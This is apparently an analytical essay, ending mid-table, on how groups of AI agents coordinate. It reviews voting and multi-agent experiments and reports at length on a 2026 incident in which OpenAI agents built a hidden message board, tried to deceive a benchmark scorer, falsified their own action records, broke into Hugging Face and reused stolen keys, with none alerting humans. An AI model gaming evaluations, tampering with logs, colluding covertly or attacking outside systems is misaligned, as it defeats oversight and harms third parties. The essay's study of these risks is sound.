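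*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time could usually manage five or six disks on their own, and almost never more.

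Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to fresh instances of gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Each instance received the rules, the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned one move and the resulting position, which went to the next instance. At least three instances answered for every move, voting continued until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and the system got every move right.

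They also worked out how the required lead depends on the length of the task. If the right answer has only one wrong rival, it wins with probability

p<sup>v</sup> / (p<sup>v</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>v</sup>)

where p is the chance that a single vote is right and v is the required lead. For p = 0.999, a lead of two votes gets through the million moves about 35% of the time, and a lead of three about 99.9% of the time. One more vote of lead is enough for a task a thousand times longer. The voting has to be frequent, though. If each instance did 10,000 moves before anyone compared answers, hardly any of them would have a correct answer to vote for.

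The experiment is strong evidence that weak instances can carry out a known plan of almost any length, but it provides little evidence about whether they can find one, because Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt. They also acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. An intruder in an unfamiliar network has no list of moves, and two sensible next steps may look too different to count as votes for the same thing. Preliminary trials in which agents also voted on how to divide up the problem were promising, but only for multiplying long numbers.

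### When copies make the same mistake

Both formulas assume that instances fail independently. Copies of one model have the same weights and usually much the same prompt, so a question that misleads one will probably mislead others. Their output is partly random, which gives them some independence, but randomness can't supply knowledge that the weights lack.

Even a small overlap in the copies' errors makes a long task much more likely to fail. In the 1,000-step task, suppose that one error in ten is one that every copy makes. Voting removes nearly all the other errors but not the shared ones, which occur about once in 10,000 steps. The task now succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 99.7%, and thirty voters would do hardly any better than three. If the copies share half of their errors, the success rate is about 61%. If they share all of them, it is 37%, the same as for one agent.

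The Towers of Hanoi is a favourable case because all the moves are much alike. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on a sample of 10,000 moves, no move was wrong in both runs. In the full run, however, a few moves were far harder to get right than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted helped, since these often came from an instance whose reasoning had gone wrong. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task.

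Instances that talk to one another before they vote can lose even more of their independence. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, describes one form of this problem as conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. Anthropic tested something similar in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments on groups of its own agents, one of which scattered the information needed for a decision among the members. According to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of the study, the groups chose the best option at most about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent could with all the information. Making the agents more sceptical led them to suppress correct objections, while keeping them open-minded made them easier to manipulate.

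### Records that outlast the instance

Isolation is good for checking but wasteful in a search, because instances that never share findings will repeat one another's work. A shared record prevents this and keeps what an instance learned available after the instance ends.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. It could build Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, so each session cost about $10 and added about 50 lines on average. The code served as the record of the work, and each new session could start from what earlier ones had left. One agent working through 2,000 sessions in a row could perhaps have written the same compiler, but more slowly. If so,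 the job was possible because the sessions shared code, not because 16 agents worked at once.

A project in mathematics is a clearer test of how much the record matters. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a team of agents had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians first proved in the 1990s. This meant writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. The agents then moved to Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that kept a single tree of statements, each linked to the smaller ones it depended on. An agent could look up which statements were ready to work on, or search plain-language descriptions to check whether what it needed was already proved. With this tree, dozens of agents finished in 11 days. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia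 laboratory, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean.

The agents' earlier attempts failed because they could not combine their work without a good record. They had the necessary mathematical skill, since they later finished the job. This supports premise 3, that coordination lets a group do what isolated members cannot.

Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) reported a second run with 1,000 agents. It used neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to direct the work. Each agent ran in its own closed-off machine without internet access. The agents shared their work through a code repository and an ordinary database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. They produced the proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than the first run, with a third of the tokens (the word fragments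 a model reads and writes).

The agents in the second run had a considerable head start. Their prompt listed 60 statements to prove, they received 47 smaller results from the first run, and their model was newer, so the extra speed can't all be due to the number of agents. But the run does show that a group with a capable enough model can organise a very large project without a purpose-built platform. Hardware limits were harder to overcome. When Anthropic tried putting 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

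### What delegation costs

In the second Fermat run, one lead agent divided up the work for 999 helpers. Even when every helper is competent, the lead has to describe each job, the helper has to read the description, and the summary the helper sends back leaves things out. A single agent doesn't lose information this way, because its whole record is in one place.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured when a group of agents is worth using instead of a single agent. They tested 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. On each benchmark they compared a single agent with four kinds of group: isolated agents whose answers a program joined together, a director with helpers, equals who debated, and a mixture of the last two. Every arrangement had the same tools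 and the same total computing budget, so the single agent could think for longer than any one member of a group.

| Kind of task | Best group against one agent | Worst group against one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Routine office work | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work, including security | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
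| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while others looked at news and figures, and the group with a director scored 63%, compared with 35% for the single agent. In Minecraft, each action changes what the player can do next, so there was little work to divide. A single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. In a directed group, one agent researched the recipe, a second checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did work that was needed.

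Groups also tended to do worse than one agent once the single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This is a rough pattern, because the statistical model behind it accounts for only 37% of the variation in results. On two of the benchmarks, each combination faced just 20 tasks. The study also found that isolated agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, against 4.4 for groups with a director. These figures estimate the extra work that poor coordination caused, while the share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3.

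The isolated groups in this study never voted, and nobody tested their answers before combining them, so their poor scores aren't evidence against repeated attempts with a reliable check. A fixed budget also leaves out speed, which may be what an attacker cares about most. Someone with plenty of stolen computing power might use fifty times as much of it to finish in a fiftieth of the time.

The best size for a group can be quite small. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) compared groups of different sizes at building web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. But this depends heavily on how well the software organises the agents. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had an older and a newer swarm each build the database program SQLite from scratch. Lin (2026) reports in *Agent swarms and the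 new model economics* that the better-coordinated swarm achieved similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

Training may make it still easier for agents to work together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would stop relying on clever prompts and start training agents to cooperate, and Crawley and Tanaka note that some recent models learn to delegate to sub-agents in training. Working as equals seems harder than delegating. Anthropic finds that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals. On projects whose parts depended on each other, its agents sometimes avoided conflicts by dividing the work so completely that they hardly collaborated.

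### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest group of agents so far to solve a famous problem was OpenAI's, which worked on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether, under these equations, the speed of a smoothly moving fluid could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and describes how the agents found the proof.

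On 1 September 2026, OpenAI started an unreleased model on all the open Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, and on some easier problems. It divided the model's agents into groups whose members could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that the equations never break down, and others that they can.

The first surprise came when nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours on one of the easier problems, showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. About 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents had the proof.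 Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Work on Navier–Stokes alone took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars".

This run used all the methods described so far. The groups made many attempts, divided up the possibilities and pooled their findings, and Lean could confirm that a proof was correct. But people made several of the most important decisions, including which problem to assign to the agents and when to share ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

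It is therefore hard to know how much the number of agents contributed. OpenAI's account includes no result for a smaller group on the same problem. A group of 1,000 agents might have found the proof a few weeks later, or might never have found it. The Euler result, which used a hundredth as many agents, suggests that the quality of the model mattered a great deal.

### Does a bigger group solve harder problems?

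In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that adding agents solves many problems faster but does much less to increase the difficulty of the problems they can solve. He mainly disputes forecasts that huge numbers of AI agents working as researchers will soon improve AI at an explosive rate. These forecasts assume that ability keeps rising steeply as agents are added. In the experiments Naam compares with them, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He plots both sets of curves for up to 100 agents, then extends them to a billion, where the forecast curves are orders of magnitude higher than the experimental ones.

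Naam also cites OpenAI's own research. The company used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relation were steady, each doubling of tokens would yield about 7% more experiments. This is weaker support than it appears, because experiments need scarce computer chips as well as agents to design them, and the extra tokens did not all go to agents working in parallel. The figures probably reflect bottlenecks in AI research more than what a group of agents can do.

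There are better reasons to take the objection seriously. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, treats a task as a network of steps, where each step can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. Adding agents lets more of the ready steps run at once, but it can't shorten the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. If a job takes one agent 100 hours and its longest chain takes 20, even ten thousand agents need at least 20 hours. Chai scores simulated groups on how many steps they finish and on the best single result they reach. A group could do very well on the first score without improving much on the second.

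Searching for an idea has a similar limit. Crawley and Tanaka assume in their model that the work grows exponentially with the number of steps an agent has to look ahead. With ten options at every step, looking one step further takes ten times as much work, so 10,000 agents could look only four steps further than one. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, makes the related complaint that forecasters of rapid technological progress rarely ask how fast people are getting better at using more research effort at once.

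The experiments by Kim and colleagues only partly fit Naam's view. Groups did badly on planning, where the steps must be done in sequence. But they did best on financial analysis, where a single agent failed about two-thirds of the time, and tended to lose their advantage on tasks that one agent could already do fairly well. Whether a task could be divided into parts evidently mattered more than how difficult it was.

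The difference between speed and ability is also less clear on very large jobs. If 10,000 agents ran for the whole 88 hours, one agent would have needed about a century to do the same amount of work on Navier–Stokes. Much of that work was surely duplicated, but even a tenth of it would take one agent ten years. For most practical purposes, one agent can't do a job that long, so a group that finishes it in a week has gained more than speed. Naam accepts that there is less experimental data than he would like, and that better ways of working in parallel could change the results. The results from Cursor and the second Fermat run suggest that such methods are arriving quite fast. Still, nobody has shown that adding agents reliably produces new ideas that a single agent would never have.

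### Where speed and breadth are enough

An attacker may not need a new idea to find a flaw in software. A large program has thousands of files, which agents can search separately, and an agent that suspects a flaw can write a test to trigger it. Finding flaws therefore suits a group well, because the work can be divided and the results can be checked. Even if Naam is right about ability, that may not be very reassuring for this kind of task.

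In the most relevant experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a machine each, a shared forum, and the same instruction to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents could review each other's discoveries, and a separate agent judged whether each reported flaw was new and real. A comparison group searched assigned parts of the code without any contact. 冷眸 gives the results for Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models. The coordinated group found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while the isolated agents found 21 using about 6.5 million.

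That is about three times as many flaws per token, but the comparison overstates the group's advantage because around half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories the isolated agents had been told to search. Inside those directories, both methods needed about the same number of tokens per flaw. They found only 12 flaws in common, so each found some the other missed.

Coordination let the agents decide where else to look for flaws, and they gradually developed their own tools and specialities. It apparently did not make them better at searching a given piece of code. This is consistent with Naam's view about ability, but it is hardly reassuring, because a flaw is useful to an attacker whichever directory it is in. Anthropic expects coordinated groups to overtake isolated ones as models improve.

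In a later Anthropic test, one agent found at most 27 of 70 bugs hidden in a body of code, while a lead agent with many sub-agents consistently found 66, according to Le Fil IA's *Claude d'Anthropic peut désormais orchestrer jusqu'à 1 000 agents IA en parallèle* (2026), an AI-written summary of a news report. The summary gives no sign that the single agent and the group had equal computing budgets, so the group may have found more because it searched more, but 66 known bugs are a problem for someone defending the code either way.

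Searching code is only one part of an attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that real attacks probably benefit more from parallel work and coordination than Anthropic's experiment suggests. In the July 2026 incident, for example, agents used exploits that others had posted on a message board, and might have failed without them. This is to be expected when an attack needs several discoveries and any member of the group can make one.

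Speed matters more in attacking software than in proving theorems, because a flaw is useful only until the software's owner fixes it. If a hundred agents can find and exploit a flaw in a day and one agent would take three months, the owner may well fix it before the single agent can exploit it.

The evidence that running many instances helps is strong for breaking into systems but much weaker for staying in them for months, which lasting operation beyond oversight requires. An instance finds out at once whether a password works, but it can't tell whether an administrator has noticed the login. If instances learn that a way of hiding has failed only when someone shuts them down, they can't try several and keep the one that works. They could vote on what to do, but copies of one model may all overlook the same alarm.

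## What happened when OpenAI's agents began working together in 2026?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI had started each agent separately to take a test of hacking skill and had tried to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and spent several days working together on ways to cheat. The incident is the most detailed evidence for premise 3, that coordination lets a group do more than its members could alone, and premise 4, that a group's aim can depart from what its operators want.

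The two main accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole affair, while *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on one week of it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

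### The first notes

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes with little or no internet access. The agents still need to install software, so OpenAI kept a shared store of software packages, using a product called Artifactory. Many agents used the same login, and they could write to the store as well as read from it.

On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which it could not open. OpenAI had made the task impossible by accident. The agent tried to reach the internet through the store, failed, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file from a protein database. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 13 May, other agents had found such notes and were adding their own.

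The agents didn't need to hack anything to leave notes, but in late May they used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, helped partly by what other agents had posted. A team inside OpenAI noticed. On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test gave themselves administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced it to the test, saw that agents were using the store as a message board, and advised that the test could continue.

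On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI then discovered the intrusion and switched to a clean copy of the store, which erased the messages. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not yet understood that the message board mattered.

Wiping the store did not change the model's weights. OpenAI had trained the main model while the board existed, and its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. The company teaches its models to share work through an official tool, and thinks the habit carried over to settings without the tool. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as agents passing on data they should have kept to themselves, rose sharply. The agents that built a new board in July had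 no memory of the old one, but their model had probably encountered the idea in training.

### A test that many agents could not pass

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which proves that the break-in worked. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

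Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give an attacker enough control to reach the flag. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators put the share at roughly 30–40%. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to end up on the board. An agent with a solvable task and a small budget usually did the task, but one with an impossible task and days to work on it looked for other ways to pass.

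OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and some had budgets large enough to run for several days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

### The message board

Late on 8 July, an agent concluded that the flaw in its task could never yield the flag. Some hours earlier, it had found it could create folders in the new store and noticed traces of other agents there. So it created a folder whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. (Other agents had started another board about five hours before this one, but it never caught on.) By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

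Within four hours, according to Greenblatt's summary, the agents had found a way to cheat that produced the correct flag for any task in the test. They could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Nearly everything the agents did afterwards, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around this check, which OpenAI's scorer didn't make.

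The error lasted because it was hard to test. An agent shut down once it submitted its answer, so it could not come back and tell the others whether the flag had passed. The agents also had the same paper and mostly the same weights, which made it likely that they would all misread the scorer in the same way. (To say that an agent "believed" something here means only that its written reasoning contained the claim and its actions fitted it.)

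About ten hours after the board opened, another agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over. Investigators call this agent PHASEONE[big], where the brackets replace a part of its name that OpenAI withheld. It assigned work on three projects: replacing the impossible programs with easier ones, tampering with the agents' own records, and tampering with the scoring.

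PHASEONE[big] sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% two days later. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received a job that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. It had a lot of influence for one instance among hundreds, but it was not in command. Other agents sent the rest of the assignments, and PHASEONE[big] played only a small part in the attack on Hugging Face.

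The agents also invented ways to organise themselves. They set up personal mailboxes, sent large files in pieces, and agreed on words for claiming a shared resource or forbidding an action. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign important messages cryptographically. These arrangements worked unevenly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead with it. Another ran a script because the message was signed, but it hadn't checked the signature. Several agents also made confident but wrong predictions about when their sandboxes would next restart.

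### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the board's research required an agent to put its result at risk. To learn how scoring worked, for example, an agent had to leave behind a small program that would report to the board after the agent submitted its answer and shut down. The agent could gain nothing from this, and a mistake might break the scoring and make it fail. Several agents did it anyway. In the most successful attempt, a dozen or more others offered help, and the program sent back the beginning of the command that starts the scorer. The agent that first proposed the method removed its program minutes before submitting because it judged the risk too high for such a small benefit.

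PHASEONE[big] assigned long-running agents to recruit volunteers. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured those that had already seen their flag, since the agents thought seeing it would lead to disqualification. One of these volunteers still had a very large budget. It hesitated, reasoned that its chances might already be near zero, and concluded "Sacrifice rational." In another experiment, a volunteer tried to force its sandbox to restart and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

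Many of these "sacrifices" came from agents that expected to fail at their own tasks whatever they did, so by their own estimate they had little to lose by giving up. Still, Wijk and colleagues found many cases in which agents helped others with no clear benefit to their own task. Explicit trades were rare, and the investigators did not notice any agents taking from the board while leaving the general work to others.

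This cooperation is the best evidence for premise 3. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The scoring experiments clearly required more than one agent, because one had to finish so that others could learn what happened next. The other milestones are harder to judge. The investigators did not test how far a single agent would have got, and they say it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

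### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of one of these projects. Agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier runs of the test, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make one of the company's servers release private files. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it for everyone, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in.

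That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server and soon became one of the attack's main coordinators. In under 13 hours, the agents went from having access in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories. In its own analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

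Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined in.

Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. But in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and Redwood say the agents could already generate the answers and mainly wanted to learn how to trick the scorer. An AI classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so most had both motives. It rated the scorer as the primary motive for about 60.

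The scorer motive is more worrying, because studying a scorer in order to deceive it goes beyond stealing answers and begins to attack the means of catching cheats. In this case the scorer was only a program, and Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about deceiving people. In the clearest examples, agents labelled malicious changes to Hugging Face's files as routine diagnostics or tests.

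The agents put a lot of work into falsifying their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made the record show a different command from the one it had run. All the cases the investigators found were small trials, and they found no agent that managed to rewrite what its record already contained. They could not rule out subtler tampering, since successful tampering would be hard to detect.

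Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some wrote that it was wrong. *Deviant Machines* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's material, quotes one that called the break-ins "clearly unethical" and refused to help. On another occasion, an agent asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request data. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. Only three to six of the agents in about 1,300 transcripts considered alerting a person, and none tried. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped that one honest instance in a large group would report the others.

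Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Activity on the board fell sharply. The remaining agents copied the private code repositories early on 13 July, and Hugging Face shut them out later that day.

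### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected its data.

On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. Agents had taken control of machines there and were reading stored passwords and keys. In a separate test the same day, agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator rights. The following day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins because of the break-in. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. The company had first suspected its own agents nine days after the first commands ran on a Hugging Face server.

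The reuse of old keys deserves more attention than it has had. The agents that stole them may well have stopped running days earlier, but the keys stayed in the store, where a different model could pick them up. An instance's access can outlast the instance, even without a plan to pass it on. This is the closest the incident came to lasting operation, although it all happened on machines that OpenAI ran and paid for.

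### How far to trust the accounts

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Their review did not cover the spring messages, the takeover of OpenAI's own machines or the company's response, so the evidence for those events comes mostly from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They took no payment, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what they mark in the text.

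The roughly 285 transcripts the investigators had at first contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit they received about 1,200 more, some of them duplicates, which brought the coverage to a little over 90%. They learned only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their records, which they would have missed if the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned.

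Three people could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. This used around $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a plainly malicious change without making clear that it was malicious. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out deliberate deception. The number of messages is therefore much more reliable than the breakdown of motives, which depends on the AI's judgement.

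The investigators also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and they did not study how its training produced this behaviour. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents. But Platformer notes that the company was not required to disclose this much detail. A similar incident at a less forthcoming company could easily remain unknown.

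### What the agents did not do

The incident provides strong evidence about coordination but very little about self-replication. The agents did not copy themselves; OpenAI started every one of them. The board grew on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI launched more batches, and when those runs ended, the agents had no way of their own to replace the ones they had lost. They controlled part of another company's infrastructure for about two days, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe any attempt to run more agents there.

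The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence and teamwork, removed its usual safeguards, and given it many tasks that no one could do. In OpenAI's later tests, the software and instructions used in its products cut the model's tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This large improvement is less comforting when an operator runs tens of thousands of agents. A hundredfold cut applied to 700 attackers would still leave seven, and opening the board and finding the logins each took only one agent.

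### Four readings of the incident

Ajeya Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, regards the incident as a major warning, and perhaps the last clear one before agents become better at hiding. She had expected the investigation to find a few separate escapes or one agent with some helpers. She compares the incident with the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier, in which a single agent would edit a test or open an answer file. The comparison is fair on scale and organisation, but her further claim that a similar jump could put agents on a path to taking over the company that runs them is a forecast. The July agents were not trying very hard to hide from people, and nobody knows how well they would have hidden if they had tried hard.

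Cal Newport considers the agents an unreliable product because he thinks a loop that automatically carries out whatever a language model suggests, thousands of times in a row, will drift from its instructions. He wants companies to stop running such experiments and regulators to hold them strictly liable for the damage. The agents certainly drifted, since they were instructed to use one particular flaw and ended up inside another company's systems. But he also predicts that drift will produce a garbled version of the original goal, which fits badly with agents that pursued a few technical aims for days and divided up the work. His correction of 1 September weakens his account further, because a way of managing one agent's prompts cannot explain why independently launched agents joined forces. He offers a better explanation in the same correction, that the model was reportedly tuned toward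 cooperation.

Newport also warns against taking the agents' written reasoning at face value. Models sometimes give reasons that have little to do with how they reached an answer, and their training data includes a great deal of science fiction about rogue AI. This is a good reason to distrust the more dramatic quotations, but it matters less for the main facts, which are things the agents did. One of Newport's readers adds that attributing beliefs to the agents is justified because it helps predict their behavior. Without the mistaken belief about the scorer, the reader argues, it is hard to see why agents that already had the answer kept working for days.

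Andrea Baronchelli interprets the incident as coordination in his essay *AI: the swarm is here* (2026), which draws on a talk that OpenAI gave in early August. In his view, the agents needed an objective, useful skills, openings to exploit and a way to share information, but not consciousness or a wish for freedom. Like Gharbawi, he concludes that testing agents one at a time is not enough.

The fuller accounts support most of this, with two exceptions. Baronchelli describes the agents as pursuing their assigned objective with destructive literalness, but many knew they were outside their task, and some gave up their own result to help others. He also treats the new board as the group's response to losing the old one. But a fresh instance started the July board and seems to have found the method on its own, so the link between the two boards was probably the model's training.

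Venkatesh Rao, in a newsletter section written with AI assistance, disagrees both with those who see a machine civilisation and with those who see an ordinary security failure. He separates three kinds of autonomy: inventing a final goal, which nobody has shown the agents did; planning their own steps, which they clearly did; and organising themselves, which they did to a considerable degree. Rao agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that there is no good basis for attributing frustration or excitement to the agents. He also accepts much of the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf's criticism of OpenAI's poor isolation and monitoring, but replies that the security flaws being ordinary does not mean the agents' organisation was.

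Rao's position fits the evidence best. It is also consistent with premise 4, because a group can depart from its operators' wishes without inventing a new final goal. The agents entered Hugging Face because they were still trying to pass the test they had been given.

He proposes settling part of the dispute by fixing the security mistakes, giving many agents hard separate tasks and a safe shared space, and seeing whether they organise again. Two later experiments partly address the question. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), researchers gave agents an impossible task, a hint that the solutions were on Hugging Face, and a board where the means of getting out were already posted. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model without OpenAI's training, stole a key and tried to fetch the answer. This suggests that joining an attack in progress is not unique to one model, though the researchers had supplied everything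 that the first agents had to discover.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) comes closer to Rao's test. Its agents began to coordinate once a single line in their setup mentioned a board they could all use. They passed on no keys, because none of the 233 agents that held one ever looked at the board. Agents evidently start talking readily when they have somewhere to do it. Sharing stolen access, which drove the real attack, may require more, such as an impossible task, several days to work on it, or a model trained to collaborate.

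## Do copies of an agent really share an aim?

Copies of an agent do not automatically share an aim. They tend to act alike because they have the same weights, but agents that act alike can still get in each other's way, like two drivers who both head for the last parking space. Premise 4 of the argument, that a group's aim can differ from what its operators want, assumes that the group has an aim. Whether it does depends on where the aim would come from.

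### Four sources of a shared aim

The simplest way for copies to share an aim is for an operator to give them all the same instruction. The thousand agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem all worked toward the same list of statements because their operator gave it to them. The operator knows what the aim is and can change it. The shared aim differs from what the operator wants mainly when the instances all misread the instruction in the same way.

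Training can also give instances a common aim without any communication between them, because every instance of a model starts with the same tendencies. Anthropic has found that copies can behave very similarly. When 30 agents on one model started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. But copies can behave alike without sharing an aim. In another test, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They all flooded the queue with automatic requests, which was bad for nearly all of them. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

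Agents with separate rewards may work toward the same outcome if it would benefit all of them. In July 2026, each of OpenAI's agents needed only to pass its own test, but a general way to fool the scorer would have let all of them pass. Agents share an aim like this only as long as their interests coincide.

Finally, instances can agree on an aim among themselves if they have some way to communicate. Agreement probably played a part in July too, when some agents risked their own task for the group. Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help "peers" in the agents' reasoning. At least three of these sources were therefore involved, and nobody has separated their effects. Michael Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents formed a tribe, with norms, sacrifices and institutions. That describes much of what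 they did, but common training and a common interest might explain it without anything like human tribal instincts.

### Two copies, each with its own score

Suppose an operator gives two copies of one model, A and B, separate tasks and tells each to maximise its own score. A copy that works alone scores 2. It can also stop to write up what it has learned for the other copy, which lowers its own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 3. The table gives A's score first.

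| | B helps | B works alone |
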